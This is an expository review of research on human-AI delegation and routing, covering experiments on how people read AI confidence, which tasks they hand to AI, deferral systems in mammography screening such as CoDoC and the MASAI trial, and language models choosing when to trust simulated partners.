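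The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence meant something different in each. The best strategy was to accept answers with confidence above 50% in the standard group, above 75% with the overconfident AI, and above 25% with the underconfident one. In the fourth group, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | Judgements correct, trials 1–10 | Judgements correct, trials 41–50 |
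|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants did as well with an overconfident or underconfident AI as with the standard one. The reversed signal was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people still scored no more than 60% in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the others. Li and Steyvers fitted a learning model, which suggests that participants at first expected higher confidence to mean higher accuracy. Those who failed to learn the reversal mostly ended up ignoring the confidence, while the rest learned to treat higher confidence as a sign of lower accuracy. A routing rule based on past results could use a reliably reversed signal as well as a normal one, since both separate right answers from wrong ones equally well.

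The conditions were unusually favourable for learning. Someone who knew what the AI's confidence meant could have judged its answers with 97% accuracy, whereas the coding models described earlier were often only slightly better than chance at telling their successes from their failures. Feedback was also immediate, which many doctors never get.

Participants had no useful judgement of their own to compare with the AI's, either. In the 150-case example, when the model gives 90%, the answer is certainly yes if the person agrees and certainly no if she doesn't. To use that advice well, she would have to learn how to interpret the model's confidence at each level of her own confidence, and the experiment didn't test whether people can do this.

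## Do people hand the right tasks to AI?

People who can delegate to an AI system usually do a little better than people working alone, but they keep many tasks that the system would have got right. In several experiments, they would have scored higher by delegating everything. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, blame poor metaknowledge, meaning that people don't know which tasks they can do. Their data support much of this explanation but also point to other causes.

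### One hundred photographs

In their first study, 449 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, classified 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. For each photograph they chose from ten categories, and a right answer earned five cents. One group worked alone. Another group could also press a button to pass the photograph to an image classifier. The researchers told this group how accurate the classifier was overall but never showed them its answers. If the classifier was right, the worker still earned the five cents.

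Fügener and colleagues also tested the reverse arrangement, in which the classifier delegates to people. They built this condition after the experiment. A third group classified all 100 photographs, and they then used the person's answer wherever the classifier's confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of the people who had worked alone.

| Arrangement | Photographs right |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
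| People who can delegate to the classifier | 74.0% |
| Classifier alone | 77.0% |
| Classifier that can delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best choice on every photograph, with hindsight | 89.9% |

Letting people delegate did not produce a statistically significant gain. When the classifier delegated, its score rose ten points, and only 3 of its 146 human partners brought the score below what it achieved alone. The threshold hardly mattered, since any value from 65% to 81% gave a score above 84%.

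The hindsight score counts a photograph as right if either the person or the classifier got it right. Combined with the other averages, it gives a rough estimate of how often an average person and the classifier were both right, how often only one was, and how often neither was.

| Out of 100 photographs | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 58.8 | 18.2 |
| Classifier wrong | 12.9 | 10.1 |

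Who answers matters for only about 31 photographs, those that exactly one of the two gets right. The classifier is right on 18.2 of the 28.3 photographs the person gets wrong, or 64%, which is lower than its overall accuracy of 77%. So people and the classifier tended to fail on the same photographs, though far from always. A person who could foresee all her failures and handed over only those would reach the best possible score. The potential gain was larger when people delegated (18 points) than when the classifier did (13), but people realised far less of it.

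### Which photographs people gave up

Fügener and colleagues measured each photograph's difficulty by how many of the people working alone got it right. Among the 59 photographs that at least 70% of them got right, the fitted delegation rate rose with difficulty, from about 2% for a photograph that everyone got right to 18% for one that 70% got right. Among the 41 harder photographs, the rate stayed between 17% and 19%, even for those that almost nobody got right.

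A second study, with 453 new participants, tested whether people simply lacked a good strategy. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. The baseline group could delegate as before. The researchers advised another group to keep only the photographs rated 4. They enforced this rule in the last group by sending every photograph rated 1 to 3 to the classifier.

| Group | Photographs delegated | Photographs right |
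|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Strategy explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Strategy enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Only the enforced strategy did significantly better than the baseline, and neither strategy clearly beat the classifier alone. People delegated much more, but they still didn't delegate the very hard photographs more often than the moderately hard ones.

Fügener and colleagues conclude that people weren't reluctant to use the classifier. People delegated the photographs they felt less certain about, and delegation more than doubled after they heard a sensible rule. But some reluctance is still possible. In the baseline group, half the participants delegated at most 8 of 100 photographs, and a quarter delegated at most one. Most people working alone scored below 77%, so most would have earned more by delegating every photograph. They needed only a realistic idea of their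 own average to do that, even if they couldn't tell which photographs were difficult.

### Did people know what they didn't know?

The main evidence for poor metaknowledge is that people's certainty showed the same pattern as their delegation. Their certainty rose steeply with accuracy on the easier photographs but barely changed with accuracy on the harder ones.

Yet overall, people were right more often when they were more certain. In the baseline group, accuracy on the photographs that people kept was 43% at certainty 1, 52% at certainty 2, 68% at certainty 3 and 87% at certainty 4. If about two thirds of the answers had the top rating and the rest were right about 60% of the time, the AUROC for predicting correct answers from certainty would be nearly 0.7. None of the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested on software repairs scored that high, though the tasks were very different.

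The two findings are compatible. People noticed that the harder photographs were hard, rating their certainty at about 2.8 on average, compared with 3.9 for a photograph that everyone got right. As a group, though, they couldn't tell the hard photographs from the very hard ones. This alone needn't have hurt them, because they were free to delegate all 41.

The damage came from people who were certain about hard photographs. Even under the enforced rule, only about half of the decisions on hard photographs went to the classifier, because people rated their certainty 4 in the other half. Fügener and colleagues suspect that people in this group sometimes overstated their certainty to stop the system from taking photographs away from them. But people who only received advice could keep any photograph, and they delegated the hard ones at a similar rate.

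### Where the lost points went

The baseline group scored 15 points below the best possible result. Part of the loss came from people keeping photographs they were barely certain about, and had about an even chance of getting right, instead of delegating them to the AI. Enforcing a stricter threshold for keeping a photograph recovered 2.7 points.

Weak self-prediction lowered accuracy much more. Someone with perfect foresight who had to hand over a third of the photographs would have included all those she would get wrong, and the team would have scored about 89%. The enforced group scored 77.5%. Perfect foresight is an unrealistic standard, because with ten options some right answers are lucky guesses. The classifier is a fairer one, and it achieved about 78% of the possible gain from delegating to people. Assuming the people in the enforced group would have scored 71.7% alone, they achieved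 about 32% of the possible gain from delegating to the classifier.

The classifier's own errors also played a part. If people under the enforced rule were right on 87% of the photographs they kept, the classifier must have been right on only about 59% of the ones they gave up. If overstated certainty had reduced their accuracy to 80%, the classifier's figure would be about 73%. Had it managed its usual 77% on those photographs, the group's score would have been between about 1.5 and 6 points higher. (These losses overlap, so they can't be added together.)

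People with a certainty of 3 were right about 68% of the photographs, so they could often do the task that Fügener and colleagues advise them to delegate. This weakens the paper's argument that delegating when uncertain is safe because passing on a task you can't do never makes things worse. The advice also relied on the classifier's average of 77% over all 100 photographs, rather than its accuracy on the ones people were unsure about. If that accuracy was between 59% and 73%, delegating at certainty 3 may have gained nothing. The manager in the earlier 100-item example made the same mistake by relying on the person's average.

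### Feedback and blurred photographs

Fügener and colleagues later tested whether feedback would help. After each photograph, 141 people saw their own answer, the classifier's answer and the correct one. They delegated 12.4% of the photographs and got 54.4% right, while a comparison group without feedback delegated 12.0% and got 53.4% right.

Carelessness is a more likely explanation for this result than poor judgement of single photographs. Over the whole session, people with feedback could see the classifier getting 77 out of 100 photographs right, and delegating everything would have raised the average score by more than 20 points. Yet half of them delegated one photograph or none. The study took place in February 2021, and Fügener and colleagues cite evidence that Mechanical Turk workers were less attentive during the pandemic. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether feedback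 would help people who were trying hard.

Another check used low-resolution versions of the photographs, which were harder than those the classifier had learned from, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 54%. People working alone got 48.1% right. Those who could delegate to the classifier got 51.2% right, but they delegated only 7.6% of the photographs. When the classifier instead delegated to people every photograph on which its confidence was below 50%, the combined score was about 63%, so its confidence still identified many of its failures on unfamiliar material. The researchers found the 50% threshold by trying every value, but it was close to the average human accuracy, which their original rule would have used.

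Laypeople doing an hour of low-paid work may delegate less well than professionals. The classifier is also old. If a newer one were right 95% of the time, people could delegate everything and would gain little from knowing their own strengths.

### Estate agents who saw how the AI worked

*Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn et al., 2025) found that professionals aren't necessarily better delegators. In the study, 149 German estate agents each had to price four flats and could leave any of them to an AI system, without seeing the system's price first. A price counted as right if it was within 10% of the listing price. Some agents, chosen at random, first saw charts of how features such as floor area and year of construction affected the system's prices.

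| | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of own prices right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Actual share right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Flats delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error of the final prices | €335,000 | €184,000 |

The agents were even more overconfident than many of the doctors described earlier. The charts reduced their overconfidence from 43 points to 29. About three quarters of that reduction came from lower confidence, and the rest came from a difference in accuracy that was not statistically significant. The charts didn't significantly change the agents' opinion of the system's accuracy either.

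Delegating more explains roughly 30% of the reduction in error. If the agents with charts had delegated 54% of the flats but chosen them no better than the other agents did, their average error would have been about €290,000. The rest of the reduction came from smaller errors on both the flats they kept and the ones they delegated. The agents don't seem to have learned to price flats better from the charts. When agents had to decide whether to delegate before reading a flat's description, those who had seen the charts priced the flats they kept no better than the others did. So they seem to have become better at delegating the flats they would have priced badly. But each agent handled only four flats, and a few expensive ones could strongly affect an average error in euros.

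Even with the charts, the agents did worse than the system alone, whose average error was about €114,000. Assigning each flat to whichever of the two would price it better would have reduced the error only to about €92,000. Agents could therefore have gained most of the possible improvement by delegating every flat, without knowing which ones they could price well.

In a second experiment, which measured discrimination, finance and insurance workers predicted whether 30 borrowers had repaid their loans. Again, some saw charts of the AI system's reasoning first. The charts reduced overconfidence from 11.8 points to 4.2. Delegation to the AI rose from 53.5% to 59.1%, and the share of correct final predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

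Von Zahn and colleagues had sorted the loans by how well other people had predicted them.

| | Other people's accuracy | Confidence without charts | Confidence with charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Harder loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

The charts widened the gap in confidence between easier and harder loans from 2.3 points to 5.2, but the gap in accuracy was 34 points. On Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's measure, sensitivity to difficulty rose from about 0.07 to 0.15, still well below the 0.37 they found in untrained participants. The charts also made people more underconfident about the easier loans. Explanations improved calibration much more than discrimination, as training had done in the experiments without AI.

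Confidence fell mainly among people who said the system's reasoning was unlike their own. Von Zahn and colleagues suggest that the contrast made them notice things they had overlooked. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people rated the similarity after seeing the charts and weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Both experiments also began with overconfident people, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The same charts might harm someone who already underrated herself, or mislead her if the system had learned a false pattern.

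### General beliefs and single cases

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegated less when they were more confident in themselves and more when they thought the AI was accurate. Each effect remained after adjusting for the other. People therefore seem to consider both their own chance of success and the AI's, which the delegation rule compares, though they may misjudge either one. Von Zahn and colleagues instead assume that people delegate mainly because they feel unable to do a task, without comparing themselves with the AI.

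Those estimates depend partly on opinions that people hold before they see any cases. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, given their age, education, occupation and working hours. Participants first rated their own and the AI's ability at this kind of task. Then, for each of 12 cases, they rated how well suited they and the AI were to judging it and decided whether to delegate it. Some participants also saw charts of the income data, of the AI's accuracy for different kinds of people, or of both.

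Among participants without charts, those whose general opinion of their own ability was 10 points higher rated themselves about 5.5 points higher on single cases. The corresponding difference for the AI was about 4.7 points. The charts didn't significantly weaken the link for people's own ability, but with both kinds of chart, ratings of the AI on single cases depended much less on people's general opinion of it.

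Participants without charts also rated the AI about 10 points higher on single cases than in general, while their ratings of themselves hardly differed. Spitzer and Holstein call this "AI optimism". Among participants who saw only the charts of the AI's accuracy, the difference shrank to 3 points and was no longer significant. The name may mislead, because the AI was right 77% of the time when the researchers tested it, and the four groups' average ratings of it on single cases were between 68% and 75%. If the ratings can be read as probabilities, people's single-case ratings were closer to the truth than their general ones. The two kinds of rating also used different scales, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

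People were much more likely to delegate a case when they rated themselves lower on it than they did in general. This shift in self-rating had a far smaller effect on whether the final answer was right, with a coefficient of 0.36 compared with 3.07 for delegation. Spitzer and Holstein take this gap as a sign that the judgements behind delegation don't match what would improve results. Some gap is inevitable, however, because delegating changes whether the answer is right only when either the person or the AI is right but not both, which was true of 31 in 100 photographs in the earlier experiment.

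More worryingly, teams did slightly worse on cases where the person rated herself above her usual level. If those ratings had reflected real strengths, she would have kept the cases she was good at, and the team would have done better on them.

### Overestimating work done with AI

People can also misjudge work they do with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that participants thought they had got about 17 right when they had got about 13. They scored about three points higher than people who had previously taken the same test without AI, but lower than ChatGPT alone.

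A second experiment, with 452 people, added a group without AI and a bonus for correctly estimating one's score. The AI users still overestimated their scores. Without AI, the weakest performers overestimated the most, while AI users overestimated by similar amounts whatever their score. Confidence in an answer was also a poor predictor of whether it was right. People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their performance less accurately.

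One possible reason is that users did little of the reasoning themselves. Most rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, and Dolan reports that they often pasted in the question and accepted the answer. People who work this way never get stuck, so they miss one of the usual signs that a problem is too hard for them. A fluent explanation may also make them feel that they understand a wrong answer well.

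People who use AI don't always overestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups underestimated their scores on a six-question final test, on average. The group without AI underestimated by an average of 0.93 questions, and the group with AI and no other intervention by 0.53, but the differences between the five groups were not significant. The groups also didn't differ significantly in discrimination, with average AUROCs of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with AI alone.

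The difficulty of the tests may explain the contrast. In the group without AI, 64 of 146 people got all six questions right or all six wrong. If most of them got all six right, the test was easy for many participants, who could not have overestimated their scores. The law school problems were harder, and people tend to be overconfident on hard questions with or without AI.

On such hard problems, overestimation can stop people from delegating at all. Someone who believes she and ChatGPT are getting 17 of 20 questions right has little reason to ask a colleague for help or to leave the questions to ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT would have scored higher alone.

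## What happens when the machine decides which cases people see?

People often keep tasks that an AI system would do better, so an organisation may prefer to let the machine decide who handles each case, as the image classifier did in the photograph experiment. In tests on past medical records, this method produced fewer errors than either doctors or AI alone. In a large live trial of breast screening, radiologists working with AI found more cancers with 44% less reading. But the tests on past records assume that people perform as well when they see only the cases sent to them as when they see every case, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

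### Predicting the doctors' errors too

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied photographs of the back of the eye, which show whether diabetes has damaged the retina badly enough for the patient to need a specialist. Several doctors had graded each photograph separately, and a panel had then discussed each one and agreed on a grade, which the researchers used as the right answer.

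One network was trained to predict where the diagnostic algorithm would fail, and another to predict where doctors would. The algorithm got the photographs on which its predicted advantage over doctors was largest, and doctors got the rest. In this retrospective test, the error rate was about 5.5% for doctors alone, about 4% for the algorithm alone, and about 3.5% for the best division of work between them.

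The algorithm was better on average, but doctors were less likely to be wrong on about 5% of the photographs, so they were still useful. The routing score could also pick out 44% of the photographs on which the algorithm made no mistakes. Even someone who minds a machine's error far more than a doctor's might automate those.

Only part of the gain came from assigning each photograph to the doctors or the algorithm, whichever was better at reading it. Each photograph the algorithm handles also frees a doctor's time for the others. Suppose there is time for one doctor per photograph. If the algorithm handles two thirds of the photographs, three doctors can vote on each of the rest. If each doctor is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. The benefit shrinks if doctors tend to err on the same photographs.

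The forecasts of doctors' errors were rather crude. The network learned to spot photographs on which doctors disagreed, so it would miss those that nearly all of them got wrong in the same way. When the researchers used the actual error rates instead of the forecasts, the results improved a lot. A clinic can't know those rates in advance, but Raghu and colleagues suggest that better forecasts of who will fail may help more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

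### Learning from the AI's score

A hospital that buys a finished AI system usually can't change it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system designed for this situation. CoDoC is trained on the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, then refers a new case to clinicians if they are right more often than the AI at that case's score.

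CoDoC thus uses a joint record, sorted by the AI's score. It models human error only as an average over all the cases with the same score, so it can't use anything that only the clinician knows. It also has few cancers to learn from. The 12,169 British mammograms used to fit it included only 243, and many different thresholds would have fitted the data equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which stops a few odd cases from moving the thresholds.

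The researchers tested it on past mammograms from 25,856 other British women, 414 of whom had a biopsy that confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two radiologists normally read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The CoDoC rows below show the settings meant to reduce false alarms.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
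| Normal double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, passing cases to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC, passing cases to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With double reading as its backup, CoDoC did slightly better than double reading alone on both measures and needed about two thirds less work from radiologists. The version with one radiologist needed only 0.15 readings per woman. It caught about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers than double reading did, a loss of 3.2 percentage points, though Dvijotham and colleagues call its accuracy superior. They treated losses of up to five points as acceptable in their statistical tests.

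A weak AI system can also help. On one American dataset, the AI alone caught 86.7% of cancers and cleared 70.0% of healthy women, compared with 96.7% and 84.5% for radiologists. CoDoC caught 96.7% and cleared 90.9%. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so a single case changes the share of cancers caught by about three percentage points.

Sometimes the AI's score is not informative enough to route cases well. The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. CoDoC reduced false alarms with three of them. For the other two, the researchers showed that no routing rule based on the score could have achieved a significant improvement.

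All these comparisons use opinions that clinicians had already given. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, described the medical setting as "hypothetical".

### A live trial

The Swedish trial MASAI tested routing during ordinary breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

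The routing score reflected how suspicious the mammogram looked. It didn't estimate whether the software or the radiologist was likely to be wrong, and the routing rule included no model of human error. The software also helped radiologists detect cancers, so the trial can't show how much of the result came from routing.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. The table's number of cancers found at screening comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that also gives the 44% reduction in reading.

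| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 and 5.1 cancers per 1,000, a difference just short of statistical significance.

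The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly succeeded, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

Screening caught a larger share of cancers in the AI group mostly because it found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, and the group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so both should have started with about the same number of cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have come to light more than two years later, or never. The position paper notes that most of them were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

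The results also depend on the software version. *Performance across different versions* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The old version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the new one to 93.5%. A hospital that installs the update therefore changes which women get two readers, even if its written rule stays the same. Both versions gave a 10 to about 45% of interval cancers, so more than half of these cancers, which screening had missed, would have gone to a single radiologist.

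### Only the hard cases

Organisations can route data labelling in much the same way. Bary and colleagues send an ambiguous image to the annotator with the best record on the labels in question. For example, an image that might show a cat or a dog would go to an annotator who has labelled 97% of cats and dogs correctly.

But her record comes from ordinary cats and dogs, and she will receive only the images the classifier can't label confidently. If those are hard for her too, she may do much worse than 97%. The manager in the 100-item example made a similar mistake by relying on the person's average. The remedy is to measure her accuracy on those ambiguous images.

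Even that may not be enough, because a change in the mix of cases can change how a person should judge the same case. Suppose 7 in 1,000 women screened have cancer, and a radiologist has learned that a certain faint shadow means cancer 5% of the time. She now reads only the mammograms that a risk score flags as suspicious, and 6 in 100 of the women flagged have cancer, so the odds of cancer are about nine times as high as before. If the shadow is still as common as before among women with cancer and among those without, it now means cancer about 32% of the time.

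If she still says 5%, she is badly underconfident, even though her eyesight and knowledge haven't changed. In practice, the healthy women who remain will tend to have suspicious-looking mammograms, so the shadow may be more common among them than among healthy women in general, and the right figure may be below 32%. She would have to learn the right figure from new feedback.

Retrospective tests can't capture such effects. The British radiologists whose opinions CoDoC used had read the ordinary mix of mammograms, and the study didn't change anyone's workload. MASAI largely avoids the problem, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. It also measured radiologists while they worked under the new arrangement, so its results include any harm from the changed routine over those 20 months.

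Twenty months is too short to show whether people lose skill through lack of practice. With CoDoC and one radiologist, people would read about 15% of mammograms. A trainee would then see far fewer cases, and hardly any clearly normal ones for comparison.

### Experts who tire

Most routing rules also treat a person as equally good all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. They correctly cleared 83% of the normal cases in the early morning, but 72% by late morning.

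Mou and colleagues built a routing system that takes such changes into account. For each item, a neural network combines the image or text with a memory of earlier items and of whether the person's latest known answer was right. It sends the person the item if she seems more likely than the model to be right at that moment. During use, the system gets feedback on her answers only for the items it sent her.

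In the first experiment, the system classified photographs with simulated annotators. The annotators' accuracy rose and fell over 50 photographs the same way three real online workers' accuracy did.

| Routing rule | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Uses time and feedback | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| The same system without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

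The system that used time and feedback did better than the classifier or the annotator alone. Most of its advantage came from information about when each annotator usually did badly, since removing all feedback lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the annotator departed from the usual pattern. If the pattern of fatigue is known, a timetable might work almost as well as constant monitoring.

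The researchers also replayed the real workers' 200 answers. The gains over the rule that ignores time were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance.

Two further tests used entirely simulated experts. In one, a radiologist who tired over the working week read chest X-rays. The new system raised the AUROC, a measure of how well patients with a condition are distinguished from those without it, from 0.79 to 0.84. But the researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. In the other, a moderator checked tweets for hate speech, and the system raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points, depending on whether the moderator got worse, got better with practice, or improved and then tired.

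In all the simulations, the simulated person's accuracy depended only on how far the session had gone. The person tired just as quickly whether they read five items or fifty, and hard items were no more tiring than easy ones. The experiments therefore can't show whether seeing mostly hard cases would itself wear people out. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may depend on difficulty.

Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely consults someone can't detect when that person's performance has recovered. Suppose a radiologist does badly before lunch and the system stops sending her cases. Unless it has learned that she usually does better in the afternoon, it has no basis for starting again. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check whether she has improved.

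### Experts with a queue

The rule for a single task compared the person's advantage with a fixed penalty for using their time. When several tasks are waiting, handing over another one also delays those that come after it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* accounts for this delay in deciding when an expert should check a language model's answer. The system either sends out the model's answer or queues the query for expert review.

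In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting query. One query arrives in every round, and the experts complete a review in 35% of rounds. The best rule sends a query to the experts if the model's chance of being right is below a threshold, and the threshold falls as the queue grows.

The last query of the day shows why. With four others waiting, adding it to the queue creates an average of 13.3 extra rounds of waiting, which cost 0.40. The review therefore costs 0.65 altogether and is worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right is below 35%. The same calculation gives these thresholds:

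| Queries already waiting | Send to an expert if the model's chance is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |

An answer with a 50% chance of being right should therefore go to an expert when the queue is empty, but straight to the user when four queries are waiting. So a team's accuracy in a quiet week may be a poor predictor of its accuracy in a busy one, even if the model and the experts are equally good in both.

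The system also has to learn how reliable the model is at each confidence level, but it gets feedback only on answers that an expert reviews. If a few answers at one level happen to be right, the system could overestimate the model's reliability there, stop sending those answers for review, and never get the feedback needed to correct its estimate. The paper's algorithm therefore starts with pessimistic estimates and sends more answers for review until it has enough evidence.

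The researchers simulated this process using two small Qwen models' answers to mathematics and medical exam questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. On mathematics, a rule that treated this share as the chance of being right did about as well as the learning algorithm. On the medical questions, even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one, and the same rule led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method.

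The simulated experts never make mistakes, however long the queue is. Real experts may hurry or tire when work piles up, which would make each review less valuable just as the wait for it grows. Mou and colleagues let accuracy change but leave out the queue, so neither paper tests changing accuracy and queues together.

### Language models that choose when to rely on others

A language model may have to decide whether to trust a partner, check the partner's work or do the job itself. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on these decisions in 324 simulated situations. Each situation involved three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a check or help a partner improve. The instructions gave the partners' chances of success and the cost of every option, so the researchers could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost.

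| Model | Decisions that were the best available | Situations with all three decisions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% |

These figures count all mistakes equally. DeepSeek made more mistakes than Gemini, but they were cheaper on average.

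The models often bought too many tests. In 32 situations, the best first move was not to test the partner, but Sonnet bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. In one example, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. Often, a test was useless because its result couldn't have changed the next decision.

Some models also missed chances to learn about a partner by working with them. In 15 situations, the best first move gave a slightly worse immediate result but showed how reliable a partner was, which improved later decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol made that move every time, Sonnet once and Haiku never. Sonnet did seek useful information when it could buy it separately. In seven matched pairs of situations, it bought the useful check every time but never chose the equally useful way of dividing up the work.

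Better estimates of the partner's reliability didn't consistently lead to better decisions. In 24 situations, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence so far. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones. Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. A model can therefore have an accurate estimate of a partner's chance of success and still delegate badly, because it misjudges the value of a check or a backup.

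The partners were simulated, and each model went through each situation only once. The test was also easier than real delegation in one respect, because the instructions stated how partners behave and the consequences of mistakes. At work, a model would have to estimate both of these and its own chance of success, which most models overestimated in the coding experiments.
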